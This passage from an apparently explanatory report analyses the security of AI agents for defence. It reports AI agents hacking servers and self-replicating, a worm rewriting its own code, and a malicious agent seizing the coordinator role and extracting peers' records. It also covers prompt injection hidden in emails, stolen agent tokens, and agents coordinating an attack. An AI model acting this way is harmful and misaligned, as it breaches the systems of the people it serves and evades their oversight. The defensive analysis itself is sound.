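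A worm can instead carry its model with it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into a server, copy a model's weights onto it and start the model there. The largest model they copied took up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, and needed two high-end GPUs. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, needed one GPU. From a single prompt, it copied itself across servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, making the three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes.

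That chain was one successful demonstration. In repeated tests with the larger model, excluding runs in which the model refused, 19 percent of first hops, 9 percent of second hops and 6 percent of third hops produced a working copy. At 6 percent, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable servers on average to produce one successor, and the worm would die out if defenders usually removed copies before they had attacked that many. Each test server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents did not have to search for it. Air and colleagues think finding exposed servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

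These rates are rising quickly. Claude models attempted the same task with the Qwen weights because they could not copy their own. Their success rate rose from 6 percent with Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The hardware requirement may also fall. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers described a program that split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little of each one's power. In October 2026, Anthropic described AI worms as "months away".

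A worm could also use stolen account keys to query a commercial model. It would then need no GPU, but the company running the model could cut off its access, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

### How much control a model restores

A model inside each copy restores the ability to change methods and some ability to choose targets. A copy could read the files on a machine to judge whether the machine belongs to the intended victim, which Slammer could not do. Guan and colleagues did not test this kind of selection because their worm was meant to infect as many machines as possible.

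Decisions that depend on the state of the whole attack remain difficult. If one copy finds the document the attacker wanted, the others keep spreading unless they can be notified. Sharing credentials and reserving targets solves part of this problem, but requires communication that defenders can observe or interrupt. The attacker also needs a channel to the copies to change the goal midway.

A worm may become harder to stop if it rewrites its own code. Guan and colleagues' worm had no instruction to improve itself, but it rewrote its code several times after failing to break in or copy itself. The researchers therefore placed their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it. An attacker has no such containment on other people's networks, and later copies of the worm might lack a stop date that was written into the first.

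## What changes when one assistant can reach every system

An attacker who wants to act on many systems at once normally has to build a way to coordinate them. If a company has connected one assistant to all its systems, that assistant can already coordinate them, and the attacker only has to mislead it or steal its credentials.

### The confused deputy

A program can do damage with its access even when nobody has broken into it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records. To update the statistics, the compiler had permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing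 file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, with no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing records could not name them as the output file.

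An assistant that can use all five of the invented company's systems is in a similar position. It works for the staff and has the company's permissions, but it also reads text from suppliers and strangers. An outsider without access to *Files* can still send messages to an assistant that has access.

### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose a supplier's email contains a line, hidden from human readers, asking for a copy of a rival's contract. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant calls *Mail*, and the assistant's software adds the email's full text to the model's context, alongside the employee's request. If the model treats the hidden line as part of its task, it fetches the contract from *Files* and sends it out through *Mail*. Each call uses a valid permission, so neither system blocks it.

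The software developer Simon Willison named this kind of attack *prompt injection*. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) explains that a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Tymshare's compiler had a separate place for the file name, but instructions to an assistant can appear anywhere in the text it reads.

Criminals have started to use the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) describes three similar methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without a click from the user.

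Many products have had this weakness. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and attributes all four attacks to the same flaw. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and another planted false material in an agent's memory.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker cannot use a hidden instruction to steal data if the agent has no access to private data or no way to send it out. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Even without email, an agent can pass data to whoever runs a website by loading an image from it or showing the user a link to click.

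Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists cases in more than a dozen products since 2023 and says the vendors usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel. This fix is harder when users combine tools from different makers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages, because no maker controls the combination.

A single tool can also have all three. GitHub's official server for the protocol let an agent open private code, publish proposed changes, and read public problem reports, which anyone can write. Researchers showed that a malicious report could lead the agent to copy private code into a public proposal.

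The invented company's *Mail* system also has all three, since it holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies. Giving each system its own agent would therefore still leave the mail agent exposed.

Meta's "Rule of Two" extends the idea to agents that can do damage without leaking anything. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to make changes or send information out (Alhindi, 2026, *Taming AI Agents with seL4*). An agent that pays invoices has the third property even if it can't send messages.

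An attack can also span several sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent finds in a routine web search can alter the agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. An agent that reads the web on Monday and handles contracts on Friday may therefore break the rule even though neither session breaks it on its own.

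### How often hidden instructions work

Measured success rates for attacks on AI agents range from zero to over 90 percent. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with carefully written attacks. On average, 91 percent of the attacks succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79 percent against agents that wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complex instructions.

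*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a much lower success rate, 2.83 percent, for attacks on GPT-5 mini in the assistant OpenClaw with no added protection. The work builds on a Microsoft contest in which participants sent 461,640 attacks to an email assistant running on older models, so attacks written for GPT-5 mini might succeed more often. Even at 2.83 percent, an attacker who sends 25 different emails has about a 50 percent chance that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent.

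*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a challenge that invited anyone to email an OpenClaw assistant and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and its instructions told it never to reveal the file. If all the attempts had been independent and equally good, no successes in 6,000 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000.

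The assistant in the challenge was also easier to defend than one working in an office. Its instructions told it not to reply to emails, and after about 500 of them it noted in its memory that they were probably part of a security exercise. An assistant that has to answer suppliers cannot treat every message as an attack. The volume of email did disrupt the service, because it led Google to suspend the assistant's account for three days.

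GPT-5 was among the models that failed more than 90 percent of the time, so the models' age alone does not explain the gap between these results. The attacks, the tools and each model's training against injection probably all matter. A company therefore cannot apply the rate from one test to its own assistant.

### Stolen keys

An attacker who has an assistant's keys can use its access without having to mislead it. Connected services commonly use OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service act in another without the account's password. In August 2025 an attacker stole the tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams made by the company Salesloft. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used them from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which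 stores companies' sales and customer records.

The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud service. The attacker also used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. CyberScoop quotes Larsen as saying Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.

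Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, suffered a similar theft in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that the intruder got into an employee's account through a small AI tool connected to Google Workspace, Google's office software. Vercel said the wider compromise of the tool potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations. *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*, from the industry security group RH-ISAC, adds that the tool's maker did not say how many of its customers were affected.

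Neither theft depended on hidden instructions, so a model better at resisting them would not have helped. The Drift case also shows that central control can lie outside the organisation. A customer that gave each of its own systems a separate agent could still have lost data, because the supplier held keys for hundreds of customers.

### Blast radius in the five-system company

The *blast radius* of a component is the set of systems an attacker can reach after compromising it. It includes the systems the component can use directly, any systems those give access to, and so on.

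If the company uses one shared assistant, an attacker who controls it can reach all five systems. With five separate agents, an attacker who controls one agent starts with one system but may be able to reach others. *Mail* receives the password-reset messages for the other four systems, so an attacker who controls the mail agent may be able to reach them all. *Files* holds suppliers' bank details, and an attacker who changes those can redirect money without access to *Payments*.

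Suppose that an attacker has a 2 percent chance of compromising any given agent over a year. If one assistant runs all five systems, there is a 2 percent chance that all five are exposed. If each system has its own agent and the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one system is exposed is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent, and the chance that all five are exposed is 0.02^5, or about 1 in 300 million. The expected number of exposed systems is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1, in both cases.

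The last column of the table adds the password resets, on the assumption that an attacker who controls the mail agent always gets into the other four systems. It leaves out the link from *Files* to *Payments*.

| | One shared agent | Five agents, no links between systems | Five agents, resets arrive in *Mail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system exposed | 2% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All five systems exposed | 2% | About 1 in 300 million | 2% |
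| Expected number exposed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

With the resets in *Mail*, separate agents leave the company worse off than one shared agent would. The chance of losing everything is still 2 percent, and the chance of losing something is almost five times as high. The company would have to move the resets elsewhere, for example to employees' phones, before using separate agents could protect it.

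Without the link, separation changes the spread of losses but not the average. Whether that is an improvement depends on how damage grows with the number of systems exposed. An attacker who has contracts, bank details and control of payments can do more harm than three attackers who each have one of them. If damage grows with the square of the number of systems exposed, the expected damage is 0.5 units with a shared agent and about 0.11 with separate ones. But if any breach forces the company to close for a week, the shared agent is better, because it causes a closure 2 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for separate agents.

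Separation can also lower the expected number of exposed systems if it makes some agents harder to compromise. An agent that runs the heating, for example, doesn't need to read suppliers' emails. If the chance of compromise falls to 0.2 percent for every agent except the one for *Mail*, and the resets have moved, the expected number falls from 0.1 to 0.028. A shared assistant cannot reduce its risk this way, because it reads strangers' mail while holding the permissions for everything else.

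### One malicious agent among peers

Separate agents usually have to pass work to one another, which gives an attacker another way in. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of agents with no coordinator. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle and chooses another agent to do the rest, so no agent sees the whole plan.

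The researchers used teams of four agents and divided the facts needed for each task among them. They made one randomly chosen agent malicious and ran 20 tasks five times each. Without an attacker, teams running on GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91 percent of the tasks. The table shows results for the roughly 70 percent of runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. The last column shows how often the researchers' proposed auditor included that agent among its suspects.

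| What the malicious agent does | Effect with GPT-6.1 Sol | Auditor names it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 100% of otherwise solved tasks fail | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% fail | 100% |
| Tells another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% fail | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% fail | 83% |
| Pads the task with irrelevant text | 7.7 times as much text to read | 100% |
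| Declares itself coordinator | 12.3 times as many steps | 100% |
| Asks another agent for its past work | Obtains 94% of the relevant records | 100% |

With one malicious agent in four, about 70 percent of otherwise solved tasks failed under the two most damaging attacks, even counting the runs that never reached that agent. The agent that declared itself coordinator edited the task to say that all work must go through it. A team designed without a coordinator can therefore end up with one that an attacker controls.

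The 94 percent covers only the records in an agent's memory that were relevant to the current task. Teams running on a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave away 55 percent because they refused more often. GPT-6.1 Sol refused to reveal its basic instructions, probably because OpenAI trained it to keep them secret, but it did not protect past work in the same way when another agent asked for it.

Laws and colleagues propose that every agent sign its messages and include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous message. The agents on OpenAI's July message board also invented signatures, but a signature shows only who wrote a message. The fingerprints link the messages into a chain, so nobody can remove or reorder a step unnoticed. This adds only milliseconds to a task. An auditor then checks the chain and gives a readable version to a language model, which names a suspect.

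On average, the auditor's suspects included the malicious agent 98 percent of the time. Precision was lower, at 83 percent, because a broken link in the chain implicates both the sender and the receiver. But the researchers told the language model that exactly one agent was malicious, so the test does not show how often the model would accuse an innocent agent in a normal run. They intend the audit for cases where a user already suspects a problem, and by then any stolen records are gone. The method also brings back a central party, the auditor, that everyone has to trust.

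A coordinator would not necessarily have prevented such attacks. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put malicious agents that appeared cooperative into centralised, decentralised and layered teams. Each of their four kinds of attack disrupted all three kinds of team, though to different degrees.

### Least privilege and separate credentials

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Alhindi applied it to a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads email, another checks invoices against orders, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them, and a coordinator divides the work. The email agent can use only the inbox, so an email with instructions to pay someone has no direct effect.

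seL4 enforces the limits. It is a small operating-system kernel with computer-checked proofs that it keeps programs apart. It uses capabilities, as Hardy recommended. An agent can call a tool, or pass work to another agent, only if the designer gave it a capability for that. The kernel also identifies the calling agent to each tool, so a hijacked agent cannot act under another's name.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, these limits cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48 to 7 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, and a newer one might have started well below 48 percent. The kernel also blocked 73 percent of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. That result depends less on the model, because the model's judgement no longer mattered once the attacker had control.

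The remaining attacks use an agent's legitimate access. For example, the approval agent can approve a false invoice, and the kernel will not block it. Text can also travel from the email agent through the invoice agent to the coordinator. The team as a whole may therefore have all three properties even if each agent follows the Rule of Two. For this reason, Alhindi analyses the permitted flows of information across the whole team before the agents run.

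This protection reduces flexibility, because the designer has to fix the agents, their tools and the links between them in advance. That suits an accounts office better than a general assistant. If an employee asked the payments team to compare two contracts, the agents couldn't do it until somebody redesigned the team.

Separate credentials apply least privilege by limiting what each key can reach. In the Drift theft, the stolen email tokens worked only for accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read the rest of a company's mail. RH-ISAC reports that broad permissions at Vercel let the intruder move from the AI tool into the company's Google Workspace. These are only two cases, but they show how much the scope of a stolen key can matter. The drawback of separate credentials is that staff have more keys to issue, renew and revoke.

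### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent that acts

Another approach splits each job between an agent that reads untrusted text and an agent that acts. In the strictest version, the acting agent never sees what the reading agent found, so instructions in the text cannot reach it. For example, if an employee asks for a reply to a supplier, the reading agent extracts the address, and an ordinary program inserts it into the outgoing message.

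*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains why this strictness makes agents less useful. An agent that repairs software has to read a bug report, try something, study the result and revise its plan. It cannot do this well if it never learns what the report says, or if it has to settle on a plan before reading anything.

In Hu and colleagues' design, the reading agent sees the acting agent's progress and sends short hints about the next step. Allowing longer hints preserves more useful information but leaves more room for an attack. They report that the design prevented prompt injection while still completing a high share of tasks. The design assumes that strong models are hard to hijack with short text. It may protect the company against hidden instructions, but a false bank account number is short enough to fit in a hint.

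Other defences have drawbacks too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight of them, and none combined strong, explainable security with high usefulness and quick responses. Willison is especially doubtful about filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

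Least privilege cannot remove access that an agent needs, such as a payment agent's ability to make payments. Chu recommends that a person approve actions that have large effects and are hard to reverse. Measurements of how much approval helps are hard to find, but the staff time it requires is easy to estimate. If the company's agents take 500 actions a day, including 10 payments to new accounts, and each approval takes two minutes, approving every action would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day, while approving only those payments would take 20 minutes.

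If the reviewer catches nine out of ten fraudulent payments, a 2 percent chance of losing money this way falls to 0.2 percent. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. Nobody can take back a leaked contract either, but the email that carries it may look like hundreds of others, and a reviewer who has to check all outgoing mail may soon stop reading it closely.

Requiring a person's approval is also inconvenient, which discourages its use. Willison notes that on several of its plans, Anthropic has made Claude Code default to "auto mode", in which it can proceed without asking a person about each action.

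Approval protects more if the payment system itself requires it, since an attacker with a stolen token can go straight to *Payments* and bypass a confirmation step built into the assistant. The reviewer should also see the amount and account number as *Payments* recorded them, because a misled assistant may describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

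## Why separate systems can fail together

Giving each system its own agent limits the damage only if the same attack does not work on every agent. Suppose the invented company runs its five agents on the same model. An email that misleads one agent will probably mislead the others too, without any coordination by the attacker. The agents might also load the same software library, run in the same cloud provider's data centre or take updates from the same supplier. Engineers call this kind of joint failure a *common-cause failure*, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as several components failing "from shared root causes".

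### A formula for shared failures

The earlier figure of about 1 in 300 million for losing all five systems assumed that the agents fail independently. A simple correction supposes that a fraction c of each agent's failures comes from a cause that hits every agent at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n agents fails with probability p, then:

P(all n fail) ≈ c·p + ((1 − c)·p)^n

With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and n = 5, the first term is 0.002 and the second is about 2 in a billion. The probability that all five agents fail together is therefore about 0.002, or 1 in 500, which is about 600,000 times what it would be if they failed independently.

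Adding a sixth agent would change only the second term, so it would barely reduce the risk. Cutting c to 0.01 would lower the risk to 1 in 5,000, still far above what it would be if failures were independent. Shared causes would account for most of the risk unless c fell below about 1 in 6 million.

The chance that at least one agent fails falls slightly, from 9.6 to 8.9 percent, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. A company that tracks only how often something goes wrong would get no warning from its records.

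Engineers estimate c by counting past failures. If the five agents had failed a total of 50 times, and five of those failures came from one event that hit every agent, c would be 5/50, or 0.1. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of reports from US nuclear plants and uses a more detailed model, which also allows for causes that disable only some of the components in a group. AI agents have no such record, and failures from two years ago involved models that companies have since replaced.

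Where data are scarce, safety engineers score a checklist of what the components share, such as their design, installation and maintenance. The company could also test all five agents with the same 1,000 hostile emails. If each agent was misled by 20 emails, and two emails misled all five, c would be 2/20, or 0.1 again. But with only two such emails, the true value could be from about 0.01 to 0.36. c would be higher against an attacker who looks for emails that work on every agent.

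### The monoculture argument

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance made the world's computers less secure. They called the problem a monoculture, the farming term for growing a single crop. If most computers run the same operating system, one attack can work on all of them. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), who also co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, compared this to the Irish potato famine, in which one disease destroyed the single variety of potato that Irish farmers had planted.

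A shared system can also do harm when nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from an algorithm, but the algorithm gives every firm the same ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second hires the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, and a mistake in the ranking can affect both hires. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses second uses an independent ranking.

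The proof uses an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. At that accuracy, the two firms would hire better people in total if both used recruiters, because a rival with a less accurate ranking more often leaves a good candidate for the other firm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever its rival does, but together they hire worse people than they would have with recruiters.

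*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that this loss is at most half the total value of the people hired under the best possible choice of rankings, for any number of firms. The result requires, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without this condition, the loss has no limit. An attacker who manipulates a shared ranking could break the condition, so the result is less reassuring about attacks than about accidental errors.

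### The case for a common system

Schneier came to see three flaws in the original argument. Computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and experts can secure one operating system better than less expert staff can secure two. Finally, two or three suppliers provide very little diversity compared with hundreds of varieties of potato, and they give an attacker more products to search for flaws.

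The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the findings of a workshop on the plan, which considered three kinds of attack:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A common system helps here, because experts can prepare one secure configuration for every machine.
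- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. A common system makes these worse, because every machine has the same flaws.
- **Trust attacks** exploit one machine's trust in another. Diversity can make these worse, because an attacker needs only one weak machine to reach the rest.

The workshop's participants recommended going ahead with the common system because they believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the configurations were secure. As a defence, they recommended software that randomly varies details such as the layout of each machine's memory, so that an attack written for one layout usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This protects secrets but does not help much if the program has to keep running.

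A widely used AI model has similar advantages. Its developer can train it once to resist hidden instructions, and every customer benefits. If the developer hosts the model, it can also fix a weakness for all customers on the same day. The choice between one well-defended model and five different ones depends on which loss the company fears most. If a breach of any system lets an attacker reach everything, as it could when password resets arrive in *Mail*, the company should worry most about its weakest agent. If the systems are properly separated and losing all five would be much worse than losing one, it has more reason to pay for different models.

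### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using different models protects the company only if they fail on different inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same developer had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may grow as models improve.

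Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen models to screen applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interview were probably unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

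Larger groups of models also fail together more often than chance would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

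effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. When k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the models count as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at the same φ could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk that a whole group fails. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, the chance that all three fail together could be a quarter or zero. It is a quarter if either all three are wrong or exactly one is, with the four possible combinations equally likely. It is zero if either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely combinations.

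Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in real data. All 67 language models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to every pair's errors predicted that they would all fail on 2.3 percent. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. In some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. A company comparing its agents should therefore check for flaws in the inputs they all fail on before treating those failures as a shared weakness.

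High confidence does not rule out a shared mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, but the test was small and the overlap between the providers was not statistically significant.

Many companies use one model to check another, so a mistake that both make is especially dangerous. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact probability that both accept a false claim. If each wrongly accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

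P(both wrong) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another kind of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A more accurate checker may therefore be more useful than one from a different developer.

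Diversity matters more when errors are rare. If each system's failure rate, p, is 0.02, lowering the correlation between failures, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the chance that two systems fail together from 0.75 to 0.55 percent. Halving p while leaving ρ at 0.36 cuts it to 0.37 percent. Both results are well above 0.04 percent, the chance of a joint failure if the systems failed independently at the original p.

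Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement, and those errors are harder to notice.

All these measurements come from test questions. They make it unlikely that agents from different developers would fail independently, but they do not give a value of c for agents that an attacker is trying to mislead.

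### One update, 8.5 million crashes

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers an update to help detect new kinds of attack, and the update crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected about 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

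The fault was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software on each machine to read 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. Earlier updates had never used the 21st value, and the program that checked updates wrongly assumed the software would supply it.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were offline throughout. Differences between machines therefore limited the damage. But withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows software to be back online.

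The outage complicates the argument that a common system is easier to patch. A channel that can deliver a fix to every customer within minutes can deliver a fault just as quickly. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did neither for the rapid updates that specified what the software should look for.

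CrowdStrike has since begun to send these updates to a small group first, and it gives customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July update to 1 percent of the affected machines and noticed the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release makes most customers wait for protection. An hour's wait is reasonable for most updates, but it would have been too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

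### Attacks on shared AI components

An attacker can deliberately exploit a component that separate systems share. In its May 2026 threat report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that leading AI models were hard to compromise directly, so attackers were targeting the software around them. That software includes the connectors that give agents access to data and the "skills" that users install to add abilities.

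In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used software projects. One was LiteLLM, software that gives a company one gateway to AI models from many providers. The attackers added a program that stole passwords and keys, including keys to Amazon's cloud service. They then made money from the stolen keys by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

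A shared gateway can undo the benefit of using different models. If the company bought its five models from five developers but connected to them all through one gateway, an attacker who compromised the gateway could steal the keys to all five. The models would share this exposure even if their errors were fairly independent. The company would have to estimate c for the whole arrangement, including the gateway, the cloud provider and the login system.

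Google's report also describes malicious skills for the OpenClaw assistant, which contained hidden code that could run commands on a user's machine. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill automatically. A shared scanner can protect every user, but anything it misses may reach many of them.

Google does not say how many organisations lost keys through LiteLLM, but it reports that Mandiant responded to numerous incidents connected with TeamPCP's attacks. The CrowdStrike crashes happened everywhere at once, whereas an attacker who has collected thousands of stolen keys can choose when to use them and against whom.

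### Copies that misbehave without contact

Copies of one model share every weakness in its weights. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 situations, and always misbehaves in those situations. If 1,000 copies work in unrelated situations, about one will misbehave. If all 1,000 face the same situation, usually none will, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all will. The average is one copy in both cases. A developer that tests the model in ordinary situations could easily miss a situation that makes every copy misbehave.

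Real copies are less uniform, because models choose their words partly at random and each copy has its own context. But agents often share part of their surroundings. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of an AI company whose agents all work on the same codebase. A file that leads one agent to misbehave may do the same to every agent that reads it. This can happen without the agents messaging each other, and removing the ones that have misbehaved would leave the file in place.

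The foundation argues that developers underestimate this risk. Some safety arguments rely on evidence that a model has no hidden goal that it pursues from one situation to the next. Many copies of a model that passes this test could still turn harmful at once in one unusual situation. The foundation recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that using a different family might improve monitoring only modestly, although they tested factual claims, not the detection of misbehaviour.

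### Correlated or coordinated

Agents' behaviour is *correlated* if they tend to do the same thing, for whatever reason. It is *coordinated* if what one agent does depends on what another has done or communicated. Coordination can cause correlation, but so can a shared model or a shared input. In the July 2026 incident, for example, some agents independently invented message boards and only later divided up the attack on Hugging Face.

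Suppose a company's five AI agents all start exporting data at nine in the morning. One agent may have persuaded the rest, or all five may have read the same hostile email. The logs might show whether the agents messaged each other, but an agent can also signal the others through a shared file that nobody thinks to check.

An experiment gives better evidence. The company can restart the agents in an isolated copy of its systems, with the same inputs but no way to communicate with each other. If all five export the data again, contact was not necessary. If only one does, and the others follow once the company restores the connection, they were probably responding to the first agent. The company can confirm this by changing only the first agent's message.

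The company would have to repeat the test, since agents do not always act in the same way. Let X be everything that two agents both received. If the agents, A and B, have no influence on each other, then:

P(A and B both export | X) = P(A exports | X) · P(B exports | X)

If each agent exports data in 30 percent of runs with the same email, and they act independently, both should do so in about 9 percent. If both did so in 28 percent, that would suggest that they are in contact or share an input the company has not identified. Cutting the connection between them would help separate these explanations, because it would not remove a hidden shared input.

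How the agents divide the work can also suggest whether they are coordinated. Coordinated agents can each take a different part, while copies that react to the same input tend to repeat one another. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because copies can also avoid repetition without exchanging messages. Slammer's copies spread their attempts widely by choosing addresses at random, and copies of one model might guess which part each would take.

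The Cooperative AI Foundation considers correlated failures less dangerous than secret coordination between agents. Agents that merely react alike cannot adjust when one of them fails or finds something useful. They can still do a great deal of damage if their first action is harmful enough by itself, such as deleting files or sending out private data.

### Failures that cross between networks

In the cases so far, one cause reaches many systems directly. A failure can also pass from one system to another and back. The company's *Building controls* cool the room that holds its mail server, and they send their alarms through *Mail*. If the cooling fails, the mail server overheats and shuts down, so no alarm can reach the staff who could repair the cooling.

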